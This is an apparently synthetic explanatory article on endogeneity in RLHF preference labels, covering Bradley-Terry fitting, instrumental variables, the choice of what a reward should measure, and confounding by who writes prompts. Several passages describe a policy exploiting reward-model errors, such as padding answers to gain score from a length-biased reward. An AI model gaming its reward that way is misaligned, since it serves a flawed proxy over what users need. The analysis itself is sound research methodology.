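# Endogeneity in Human Preference Labels and Instrumental-Variable Corrections for Reward Models

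## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what endogeneity means

A reward model scores an AI system's output, usually text, by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, the rater, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Each choice is a preference label, and from many thousands of labels the reward model learns to score chosen responses above rejected ones. Developers then train another AI system, the policy, to produce responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have used it to fine-tune large language models, including ChatGPT.

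A rater's choice depends partly on factors missing from the reward model's data, such as whether the rater knows the subject, wants a quick or thorough answer, or is tired. If these factors are unrelated to the responses the rater sees, they act as noise, and more data reduces their influence. When they are correlated with the responses, the reward model attributes their effect to the responses, and more data makes its estimates more precise without removing this error. Economists call this problem endogeneity and have worked on remedies since the 1920s, chiefly instrumental variables and control functions.

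### Collecting the comparisons

The usual template is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selected them with a screening test, and gave them written instructions and a chat room for questions. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and some submitted by customers trying out earlier versions of the model. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. The contractors who produced the training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

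Ordinary users now supply labels too. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes chat products that ask users to choose between two answers side by side, and public sites such as Arena, where visitors compare models and may declare a tie. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but the researchers trained the reward model only on which response was preferred, as is common practice.

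*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares the textbook's title, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which is more up to date but also much longer and more cautious. Any of these differences could explain the choice, and the label does not show which did.

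### Fitting the reward model

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each response a positive strength p, and suppose that a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and divide top and bottom by exp(r_A). The result is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B),

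where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give one half, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Put another way, the difference in reward is the log odds of the choice. The agreement rate among the InstructGPT contractors gives a rough sense of scale. If every pair had the same difference in reward, and the contractors chose independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that the better response won about 84% of the time, a difference of about 1.6. Real pairs are a mixture of easy and hard ones, but noise is evidently a large part of the data.

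Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood: they look for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. With w for the chosen and l for the rejected response in each pair, and θ for the parameters of the reward model, they maximise the log-likelihood

ℓ(θ) = Σ log σ(r_θ(w) − r_θ(l)),

where the sum runs over all pairs. In practice they minimise its negative. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by 3 points adds only 0.05 to this loss, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by 3 points adds 3.05, so training works mainly on the pairs where scores and choices disagree.

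The scorer is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. The difference in reward between two responses is then the same weighted sum of the differences in their features, so fitting the reward model amounts to a logistic regression of the choice on those differences. In a language model, the features are the entries of an internal vector (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and training changes the features along with the weights. It still helps to think of the model as a regression, because most of what econometrics offers starts from there.

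Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect the likelihood, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes no probability, even if the constant varies by prompt. OpenAI therefore had to choose a zero point, and set the average score of the contractors' demonstration answers to zero. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, so they provide less information than the same number of independent pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together in one batch prevented this.

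Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. During this step, the policy picks up the reward model's errors. For example, if the reward model scores long responses too highly, the policy learns to write longer responses.

### The rater as an economic chooser

Economists reached the same formula from another direction. In a random-utility model, which *Learning in Random Utility Models Via Online Decision Problems* (2025) traces to work by the economist Jacob Marschak and others around 1960, a person attaches a utility to each option and takes the option with the highest. The utility has a part that the analyst models and a part that the analyst cannot see:

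U_A = r_A + ε_A and U_B = r_B + ε_B.

The person picks A whenever ε_B − ε_A is smaller than r_A − r_B, so the probability of choosing A depends on the distribution of the noise. If ε_A and ε_B are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows a logistic distribution and the probability of choosing A is σ(r_A − r_B). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* and note that researchers first used such models to study how people tell stimuli apart and choose between means of urban transport. With normally distributed noise, the same reasoning gives the Thurstone–Mosteller or probit model (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, 2025).

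"Independent" covers two different assumptions here. One is that the noise terms of the two responses are independent of each other. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) object to this assumption because it reduces everybody's preferences to one universal utility function. Someone who likes one terse answer probably likes other terse answers, and independent noise rules that out. They prove that, in a probit model with correlated utilities, no number of pairwise comparisons is enough to identify the correlations, but choices of the best of three responses are.

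The other assumption, which endogeneity violates, is that the noise is independent of the prompt and the responses. This assumption usually goes unstated, but Kallus (2025) states it in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, which recasts preference learning as an econometric model of binary choice. The rater prefers one response to the other with probability Φ(difference in reward), where Φ is an unknown cumulative distribution function. Under the random-utility interpretation Kallus gives, the rater adds a noise term to each reward and picks the response with the larger sum. The noise is independent of the prompt and both responses, and it represents how individuals' valuations vary around a common mean.

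The logistic curve can bias the inferred rewards if it is wrong, and Kallus shows that developers can do without it. Suppose that the policies under consideration include the best one, the policy with the highest average reward among those within a set distance of the starting model. Comparing the best policy's probabilities for the two responses with the starting model's then gives a single number, or index, for each pair, and the prompt and responses affect the choice only through that index. Econometricians call this a single-index model and have long known how to estimate one when the curve from index to probability is unknown. They usually want the parameters of the utility function, but Kallus wants only a good policy, which is less demanding.

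This more general model still assumes that the noise is independent of the prompt and the responses. Φ can have any shape, but it must be the same for every prompt and every pair of responses. If the raters who care most about detail also tend to see a particular arrangement of detailed and terse responses, the distribution of the noise changes with the responses, and a more flexible Φ does not correct for that.

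### Endogeneity in a linear regression

What goes wrong is easiest to see without the logistic curve. Take the regression

y = β₀ + β₁x + ε,

where β₁ is the effect on y of changing x, and ε gathers up every other cause of y. Least squares recovers β₁ in a large sample if x and ε are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, x is endogenous and least squares settles on some other number. The textbook chapter *Instrumental Variables* arranges the possible assumptions by strength: zero covariance between x and ε is the weakest, then comes the requirement that the average of ε be the same at every value of x, and full independence is the strongest. A linear regression can manage with the weakest. Kallus's condition on the noise is the strongest.

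The correlation can arise in several ways. The regression may omit a variable that affects y and is correlated with x. For example, holidays raise both the demand for flights and the price of tickets, so an analyst who ignores the calendar may conclude that higher prices increase sales. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) uses this example throughout. Another source is simultaneity, where x and y determine each other, as price and quantity do in a market. A third is measurement error. If the analyst records x with random error, the error also enters ε and biases the estimated slope towards zero. Finally, selection occurs when people's values of x, or their presence in the data, depend on factors related to y. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, refers to both selection and simultaneity when he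 writes that endogeneity arises "because agents sort and markets clear".

The omitted variable deserves a derivation, since the same algebra serves for much of what follows. Suppose the truth is

y = β₀ + β₁x + γq + v,

where q is a variable that the analyst does not observe and v is unrelated to both x and q. Least squares of y on x alone estimates Cov(x, y) / Var(x). Substituting for y gives

Cov(x, y) = β₁ Var(x) + γ Cov(x, q),

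because the covariance of x with v is zero. Dividing by Var(x),

estimated slope = β₁ + γ · Cov(x, q) / Var(x).

The last term is the omitted-variable bias. It multiplies the effect of q on y by the slope that a regression of q on x would give, and if either of these is zero the bias vanishes. When both have the same sign least squares comes out too high, and when the signs differ it comes out too low. The size of the sample appears nowhere in the formula. (Pairwise data complicate matters, because part of q can cancel when a rater sets one response against another.)

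### A worked example

Suppose a chat service asks its users to rate single responses. Let x be the length of a response, y the rating, u how engaged the user is, and e everything else that affects the rating, all as deviations from their averages. Engaged users write fuller prompts, which draw longer responses, and they also rate generously whatever they get. The service runs an experiment on top of this: in each conversation it pushes the length of the response up or down by a random amount z. In numbers,

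x = z + u
y = x + 2u + e,

where z, u and e are independent of one another and z and u each have variance 1. The true effect of length is 1. Make a response one unit longer, for the same user, and the rating rises by one.

Least squares gives a different answer. The variance of x is 2 and its covariance with u is 1, so the covariance of x with y is 2 + 2 = 4 and the slope is 4/2 = 2. The bias formula also gives 1 + 2 · (1/2) = 2. Half of the apparent effect of length comes from the engagement of the users who receive long responses.

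The wrong slope of 2 predicts ratings better than the true slope does. Its errors have variance 2 + Var(e), compared with 4 + Var(e) for the true slope. As long as users and prompts stay the same, a long response is a sign of an engaged user, so it makes sense to expect a higher rating. But a policy that learns to write longer responses raises x without making users more engaged, so it gains only half of what the regression predicted. Reward models are in the same position, because developers fit them to predict choices and then use them to change the responses.

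The random push z offers a way out. Its covariance with x is 1. Its covariance with y is also 1, because z has nothing to do with u or e and reaches the rating only by way of length. The ratio

Cov(z, y) / Cov(z, x) = 1

is the true slope. A variable that can do this is an instrument, and it has to meet three conditions. It must shift the endogenous feature, which econometricians call relevance. It must be independent of the unobserved factors. And it must affect the outcome only through the feature in question, which is the exclusion condition. Many texts, *Instrumental Variables* among them, merge the last two into one requirement that z be uncorrelated with the error term, but they fail for different reasons and it pays to keep them apart.

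We can check relevance by regressing x on z. Independence holds here because the service drew z at random. If the instruction to write more had reached engaged users slightly more often, with a covariance of 0.2 between z and u, the ratio would have been 1.6/1.2, or about 1.33. Randomisation does not guarantee exclusion. Suppose the instruction also made the responses clearer, and this added 0.5z to the rating directly. The ratio would then be 1.5, however carefully the service had randomised. A weak instrument increases the bias from such a direct effect. If z moved length by only a tenth as much, so that x = 0.1z + u, a direct effect of only 0.05z would also give a ratio of 1.5. We cannot determine from the data whether exclusion holds, so the case for it has to rest on knowledge of how z works.

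Most instruments in economics do not come from experiments. For airline tickets, Wu and colleagues give the example of fuel cost, which changes ticket prices for reasons unrelated to holidays and does not otherwise matter to passengers. They credit the idea of instruments to the economist Philip Wright, who introduced it in a 1928 book on tariffs on animal and vegetable oils.

Two procedures use the instrument. The first, two-stage least squares, starts by regressing x on z. In the example, the coefficient is 1, so the predicted value of x is z, the part of length due to the random push. The second stage regresses y on this predicted value and gives a slope of 1. User engagement does not affect this slope because the predicted value excludes the part of x that comes from engagement.

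The control function uses that leftover part. Its first stage is the same, but the analyst keeps the residual, x − z, and adds it to the second regression alongside the actual x. In the example the residual is exactly u, so regressing y on x and the residual gives a coefficient of 1 on length and 2 on the residual. A coefficient of zero on the residual would have meant that x was not endogenous. If length also varied for some random reason w unrelated to the error, the residual would be u + w and its coefficient would shrink, but the coefficient on x would still be 1, because the residual would still account for all of the correlation between x and the error.

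In a linear model the two procedures give identical estimates, but they differ when the outcome is a choice and the model is logistic. *Control Function Methods in Applied Econometrics* (Wooldridge, 2015) points out that a control function can often be justified in such models where plugging in predicted values is known to fail. The example also assumes that length has the same effect on everyone. If it does not, the ratio is an average effect for the users whose responses the instrument changed, and these may not be the users the analyst wanted to study.

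### Two fields with the same hidden quantity

Reward modelling and the economics of choice both try to infer an unobserved utility from observed choices. Rawat calls the reward model a binary logit and traces current methods for training language models on preferences back to Daniel McFadden's work on choice in the 1970s. Discrete-choice economists treat endogeneity as a standard problem. Train (2012), in *Endogeneity*, a chapter of a textbook on choice models, opens with the case of a product whose unobserved attributes affect its price. Buyers respond to both quality and price, but the analyst sees only the price and so underestimates how much high prices put buyers off. The same question arises in RLHF, with a response in place of the product and its length in place of the price.

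In Train's example, the economist lacks a fact about the product. A reward model, by contrast, reads the whole response, so in principle the only missing information is about the rater. The developer also has more control over the data than most economists do. Rawat contrasts economists, who mainly have to use the data that markets produce, with reinforcement learning researchers, who are used to generating as much data as they like from a simulator. Preference data fall in between, because a developer can randomize which responses a rater sees but cannot control what users ask or what they want from the answer.

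The aims also differ. An economist studying purchases normally wants to estimate the buyer's own utility. OpenAI told its contractors to do their best to infer what the person who wrote the prompt had intended, so each label reflects a contractor's estimate of someone else's utility. OpenAI acknowledged that the contractor's reading might differ from the user's intention.

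## Deciding what the reward should measure

OpenAI decided what its labels should record when it told contractors to work out what the writer of the prompt had intended. Projects often leave this undecided, and then nobody can say whether the reward model is biased. An estimate is biased if it differs systematically from the target quantity, which is what the developer wants to know, so the same estimate can be right for one target and badly wrong for another. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes choosing the target, more than fitting richer models, as the central challenge when raters differ. The choice of target also determines whether an instrument is useful.

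### Four possible targets

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes preference labels as potential outcomes, the statistical term for the results a person would have under different treatments. Here the treatment is a prompt x with two responses, y and y′. The potential outcome L(x; y, y′) is 1 if the rater would choose y and 0 if they would choose y′. Each rater has a potential outcome for every possible prompt and pair of responses, but the data contain only the outcomes for those the rater saw.

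The most obvious target is the average rater's reaction to a whole response. This is the average of L(x; y, y′) over a stated population, which is the share of people in it who would pick y if they all saw the pair. Accuracy, tone and length all count towards it, regardless of why they sway people.

A developer may instead want to know how one feature affects that reaction, such as how much the share would change if y were a hundred words longer and otherwise the same. This condition is hard to meet because longer answers usually contain more content. *RATE* (2024) approximates it by having a language model make an answer longer or shorter and "change nothing else". Because rewriting alters other things too, the method then has the model rewrite the rewrite, and this second pass changes the estimates considerably. *RATE* measures how length affects a reward model's score, so a developer who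 wants to learn how length affects people would have to show them the rewrites.

The target can also be the reaction of a particular group, such as doctors or paying customers, which is the average of L among raters in that group. Or it can be the judgement that a well-informed rater would reach after checking the facts and reading both answers to the end. That judgement is a different outcome from L, and perhaps no rater in the dataset ever produced it.

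The worked example from the previous section shows how much these targets can differ. Each unit of length raised ratings by 1, while least squares gave a slope of 2 and the instrument gave 1. Suppose the effect of 1 is the average of two equally large groups, experts with a slope of 0.5 and novices with a slope of 1.5, and that expertise is unrelated to engagement and to the random push. Suppose also that if users had checked the answers, their ratings would have risen by only 0.4 per unit.

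| What the developer wants to know | Correct slope | Error of least squares | Error of the instrumental estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How ratings vary with length in the existing data | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Effect of length on the average user's rating | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Effect of length on an expert's rating | 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Effect of length on an informed user's rating | 0.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |

The instrument is flawless by construction, yet it gives the right answer in only one row. (Length is the only feature in this example, so the average user's reaction to the whole response and the effect of length coincide.)

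### Why predicting the labels is not enough

The first row of the table is enough for someone who only wants to forecast the next batch of labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the conditions for going beyond forecasting. The choice a rater would make between any two responses must be independent of which prompt and responses the rater sees, and every prompt and pair of responses must have some chance of appearing. Under these conditions, the share of raters who chose y after seeing a pair equals the share of the whole population who would choose it.

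No collection of text literally meets the second condition, because almost every possible response is missing from it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of underlying features determines the reward, and require only that every combination of those features can appear. Even this weaker condition often fails. For example, if raters care only about the number of relevant facts in an answer, and each fact in the training data takes 40 words, then a reward model that counts facts and one that divides the word count by 40 predict the labels equally well, even on held-out data from the same source. But a policy trained on the word-count reward can write 400 words containing two facts and get the score of an answer with ten.

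This failure can occur without any unobserved rater factor. Optimisation pushes the policy towards responses on which the two reward models disagree, and the training data contain no such responses. Rawat describes a similar problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed log of past decisions. In one set of experiments, standard algorithms produced worse policies than the mediocre one that had generated the log, and the gap widened as the log grew. A target quantity therefore has to cover the responses the policy may come to produce, as well as those raters have already judged.

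### Confounding, rater error and differences in taste

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who use a chat service. The experts ask about niche topics, so they receive answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than other people do. Expertise is a confounder here because it affects both the responses shown and the choice made. If the developer assigned prompts to raters at random, expertise would no longer affect which responses raters see. Experts would still like jargon more than laypeople do, but this difference in taste would not confound the average over all raters. That average might still suit neither group.

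Whether the confounding matters depends on whose preferences the reward should measure. If niche questions come from specialists, and the service picks the two responses without regard to who is asking, the labels on those questions correctly measure how the people who send them react. The reward model can learn these reactions because it takes the prompt as input. A developer whose users write their own prompts may want this, since "correcting" the reward towards the average user would give specialists answers written for laypeople. The confounding does bias the reward if the developer wants to measure the general public's reactions or plans to offer the model to a different set of users.

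Rater error is different because the response itself causes the choice, but for a reason the designer does not want to reward. For example, a rater may take length as a sign of thoroughness and pick the longer answer without finishing either. This is an error if the reward is meant to measure informed judgement, but not if it is meant to measure how raters react.

In real data, the link between length and ratings can have several sources. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 responses in PRISM, where participants scored up to four answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. Of twelve measured features, length had the strongest link with the score. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher, after adjustment for the other features, the model that wrote the answer and its position on the screen.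 Because the analysis compares answers that one person saw in one conversation, a rater's general generosity or engagement cannot explain the link, but the content that comes with length can. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names, a rough proxy for information, had almost no such association. At equal density, a longer answer contains more of them, so raters were not necessarily mistaking length for substance.

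The weight participants gave to length also depended on their tastes. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave it less weight. The weight rose when prompts were longer or the topic was controversial. The differences between people were stable, but with a median of six conversations each, the best use of personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by only 0.13 percentage points. A developer who wants to predict the reactions of individuals, or even of small groups, will need much more data per person.

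An experiment with lawyers comes closer to showing that length affects which answer people choose. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising attorneys preferred the better version 66.9% of the time. The better versions were also longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and collected 300 more judgements. If being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of its advantage over chance is associated with length. Yang and colleagues do not call this a bias, because good legal work often consists of edge cases and detail that take up space.

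The case for rater error is stronger in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preferred clinical answers were systematically longer than rejected ones, and that preference scores were negatively associated with the safety-critical parts of an evaluation rubric. A developer who wants safe advice therefore cannot treat such labels as the target with random noise added. The case is less clear outside such domains. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing the influence of length, but leaves open whether human preferences should be independent of it, because people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

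### What an instrument for length recovers

Suppose that raters do choose long answers partly because they are long. In the worked example, the slope of 1 might consist of 0.4 that informed users would also give and 0.6 that comes from mistaking length for thoroughness:

y = (0.4 + 0.6)x + 2u + e.

The instrument still gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. It removes the influence of engagement but keeps the whole mistake, because an instrument for length estimates the total effect of length on ratings, including any part that comes from misleading raters. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 would have produced the same data, so a stronger instrument or a larger sample would only measure the sum more precisely.

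This contradicts a claim in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which recommends instrumental variables to correct reward models that favour long, heavily formatted or confident answers. It argues that the method estimates the effect of response quality on preference "purged of surface-feature confounding". But in the paper's own causal diagram, the response affects its surface features, which in turn affect the reward model's score. Surface features are therefore a mediator, as the paper itself calls them. Instruments deal with common causes, but when an instrument changes the response, that change still affects the score through every path, including the one through length.

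The argument against instruments holds only if length itself causes the excess preference. If long answers win because the raters who like them also see them in particular arrangements, the problem is confounding, and a valid instrument removes it.

An instrumental-variable correction applies only to the feature that the instrument shifts. If a developer could vary the accuracy of answers at random while holding length and style fixed, they could estimate the effect of accuracy on raters' choices without bias from length. A reward built from accuracy alone would then be free of length bias, but only because the developer had decided that length should not count and had left it out. Raters' errors in judging accuracy would remain. If raters miss half of all factual mistakes, the estimated effect of accuracy will be too small.

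It is hard to find an instrument that changes the length of an answer without changing its substance. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what happens when a language model learns that its user prefers short answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the median answer fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of critical items that it kept fell from 88% to 70%. The share of optional items fell further, from 45% to 23%. An instrument based on such an instruction would estimate the joint effect of fewer words and less substance. The developer may need that estimate if the policy will also lengthen its answers by adding substance, but it is the wrong estimate if the policy learns to pad them.

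If length misleads careful raters less than others, an instrument that mostly changed the answers shown to careful raters would give a smaller slope than one that changed the answers shown to everyone. The smaller slope might be closer to the informed judgement, but only by luck.

The original labels do not contain enough information to separate taste from error, so the developer has to vary something about the rater. For instance, the developer could give a random half of the raters a fact-checking tool and extra time. If the causal effect of length were 1 without this help and 0.4 with it, the difference of 0.6 would measure the error, provided the help made raters well informed and did not change what they wanted from an answer. Labels from experts who have verified the answers would also work but cost more.

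### When raters disagree and nothing is confounded

A reward model can also fail to measure what the developer intended even when the developer has randomised everything. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context largely overlaps with unobserved rater factors, and it can cause problems even when it is uncorrelated with the responses.

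In "Distributional Preference Learning", Siththaranjan et al. prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each option wins against the others. This score depends on how many people prefer an option and largely ignores how much they care. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot has users who are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it.

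Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, reduce the problem to two kinds of user and two options. One option is a default with utility 0 for everyone. The other gives 70% of users a utility of 1 and the remaining 30% a large loss, say −10. Its average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so by that standard the policy should avoid it. Both users and pairs are random draws, and each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The share who pick the harmful option is

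0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−10) ≈ 0.512.

A reward model that fits this share gives the option a reward of about +0.05, and the policy learns to choose it. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 10, the learned reward would barely change, because the minority already votes against the option almost every time.

An instrument would not help here because random assignment already makes the responses independent of the users. Each user's deviation from the average utility has mean zero for every pair, so it is uncorrelated with the responses. But its distribution is skewed and differs from pair to pair, which violates full independence. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least squares still recovers the average utility if people report utilities directly, whereas a logistic model of choices may not. They also show that the reward model ranks responses by average utility if the deviations are independent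 across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution for each, but correlated tastes violate that condition.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank options by average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has. Aouad and colleagues add the assumption that tastes are symmetric around their mean. Their sign estimator looks for rewards that put as many pairs as possible in the order that raters chose, which under this assumption gives the same ranking as average utility. In tests on simulated users modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. But it would not fix their own two-type example, where tastes are far from symmetric and 51.2% of choices favour the harmful option.

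Whether the standard reward model fails in that example again depends on the target. If the developer wants to know what share of users would choose each option, 51.2% is correct. It is wrong only if the developer wants average utility, which requires adding one person's gains to another's losses. Developers cannot use statistics to decide which of these a reward model ought to represent.

### Whose judgement counts

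Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear why raters' judgements should count, and distinguishes three possible reasons. On the extension model, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Coyne places InstructGPT here because OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it screened contractors for agreement with them. On the evidence model, raters supply information about something independent of the designers, such as whether a dosage is correct or what a community finds offensive. Anthropic's early work fits this model, since the company mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. On the authority model, raters have a right to decide because they represent the public, much as a legislature does.

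Each model of the raters' role implies a different target for the reward, and so a different definition of error. Take a rater who picks the longer of two answers because it is longer. If raters extend the designers' judgement, the label is wrong whenever the designers would have chosen the other answer, and the designers may overrule it. If raters provide evidence about a dosage, the label is wrong when the longer answer gets the dosage wrong. If raters have authority, the label is a vote, and a developer who applies a statistical correction for length is overriding that vote.

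The models also call for different ways of collecting labels. Checking whether raters agree is sensible if they are all tracking the same facts or the same designers' views, but makes little sense if they are supposed to represent a divided public. Coyne considers it inconsistent to combine authority with extension, for instance by removing raters who disagree with the designers and then presenting the rest as speaking for the population.

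Mixing targets also causes practical problems. Anthropic's public preference dataset combines labels from raters who judged helpfulness with labels from raters who judged harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of labels and on the combined data, without marking which instruction each rater had followed. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, and the one trained on helpfulness labels did so for 52.4%. The model trained on the combined data did so for 25.1%, although nobody had decided how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

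Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining answers. Experts might judge factual accuracy, a representative sample might decide how a model should handle political controversy, and the company might choose the tone. Reward modelling would then involve several rewards with different targets, and an instrument that suits one might be useless for another. The developer would still have to weigh the rewards when they conflict. Coyne leaves open how to do this, and notes that it raises the same choice between extension, evidence and authority.

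## Finding where unseen rater factors become correlated with the responses

After choosing a target quantity, a developer needs to find out whether any unseen rater factors are correlated with the responses. The developer cannot determine this from the labels alone, because the data does not include those factors. But the developer usually knows how the data was produced, and any correlation must enter during that process, whether when a person writes the prompt, when a model generates the responses, when a vendor picks the rater, or at some later step. The developer can check each of these steps and often change it.

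### What random assignment guarantees

We can look for places where unseen rater factors become correlated with the responses by checking the conditions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set for generalising from the raters who saw a pair to the whole population. As before, L(x; y, y′) is 1 if a rater would prefer y to y′ as an answer to prompt x. X, Y and Y′ are the prompt and responses that a rater happened to see.

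Two of the conditions are already familiar: L(x; y, y′) must be independent of X, Y and Y′, which is called unconfoundedness, and every prompt and pair must have some chance of appearing, which is called positivity. Consistency is an additional condition. It requires the recorded label to equal L(X; Y, Y′), the choice that this rater would make about this pair, and it fails if the choice also depends on something outside the definition, such as which answer appeared on the left. Together the three conditions give

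average of L(x; y, y′) over everyone
= average of L(x; y, y′) among raters who saw x, y and y′
= average label among raters who saw x, y and y′.

The first equality holds under unconfoundedness and positivity, which ensures that such raters exist. The second holds under consistency. If unconfoundedness fails because of some rater characteristic C, such as expertise, the analyst can apply the same argument separately at each value of C. Positivity must then also hold at each value of C (the overlap condition), so experts and laypeople must both have some chance of judging every kind of response.

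Unobserved rater factors threaten unconfoundedness, but a developer can make it hold by design. The developer draws a prompt from a list, generates two responses from that prompt alone, and assigns a rater at random. Random assignment makes the rater's expertise, purpose, mood and beliefs independent of the prompt and both responses. It does the same for factors nobody has thought of, which no questionnaire about the raters could cover.

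If users write their own prompts but the responses depend only on the prompt and on chance, the unobserved factors are independent of the responses given the prompt, and the labels still correctly describe the preferences of the people who send that prompt. But the reward model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so when it generalises, it can apply the tastes of people who ask about one topic to people who ask about another.

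### Who writes the prompt

In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts and laypeople, expertise affects both the questions people ask and the answers they prefer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts are 20% of users and that 80% of experts but only 30% of laypeople prefer a technical answer to a plain one. If all users judged the pair, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% would choose the technical answer. But if an expert is six times as likely as a layperson to ask the question, experts write 60% of these prompts, and the share choosing the technical answer in the data is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. The majority choice changes from the plain answer to the technical one even though each group's preferences stay the same.

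The remedy is to give raters prompts that somebody else chose. Most public datasets don't even let an analyst check for the problem. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's dataset and PRISM each have one rater per prompt, so an analyst cannot tell whether an unusual judgment is due to the prompt or the rater. The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, mixes prompts that raters wrote with prompts fixed in advance, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. However, the fixed prompts only open the conversation, and raters wrote every later message themselves. A separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries comes much closer to the ideal, because each participant saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60.

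A drawback of assigned prompts is that raters have to guess what the asker wanted, as OpenAI's contractors did. A developer who wants to know how people react to answers they need may prefer to have raters write their own prompts and accept the resulting correlation between unseen rater factors and the responses.

To measure the damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated it with Anthropic's dataset, usually called HH-RLHF. In the original data, raters who judged helpfulness mostly saw ordinary requests for assistance, while raters who judged harmlessness saw prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The rater's objective therefore matches the type of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so that each pair had a judgement on both objectives. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary the parameter

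ρ = P(the type of prompt matches the rater's objective)

from 0.5, where the two are unrelated, to 1, where they always match as in the original data. They built six training sets of 30,000 examples, each with equal numbers of the two objectives, and trained three designs of reward model on numerical representations of the text from the language model Llama 3 8B.

The base model feeds the text and the objective into one network. The multihead model first converts the text into shared features without using the objective, then passes them to one of two scoring networks, depending on the objective. The adversarial model adds another network trained to predict the objective from the shared features, and training adjusts the features to make this prediction fail. This is meant to remove information about the type of prompt, which the reward model might otherwise wrongly treat as a cause of the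 choice, while keeping the features that matter to raters.

The table gives percentage accuracy on new pairs. In mismatched pairs, the objective does not fit the type of prompt, so these pairs show what would happen if raters with one objective judged the other kind of conversation.

| ρ in training | Mismatched: base | Mismatched: multihead | Mismatched: adversarial | Matched: base | Matched: multihead | Matched: adversarial |
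|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

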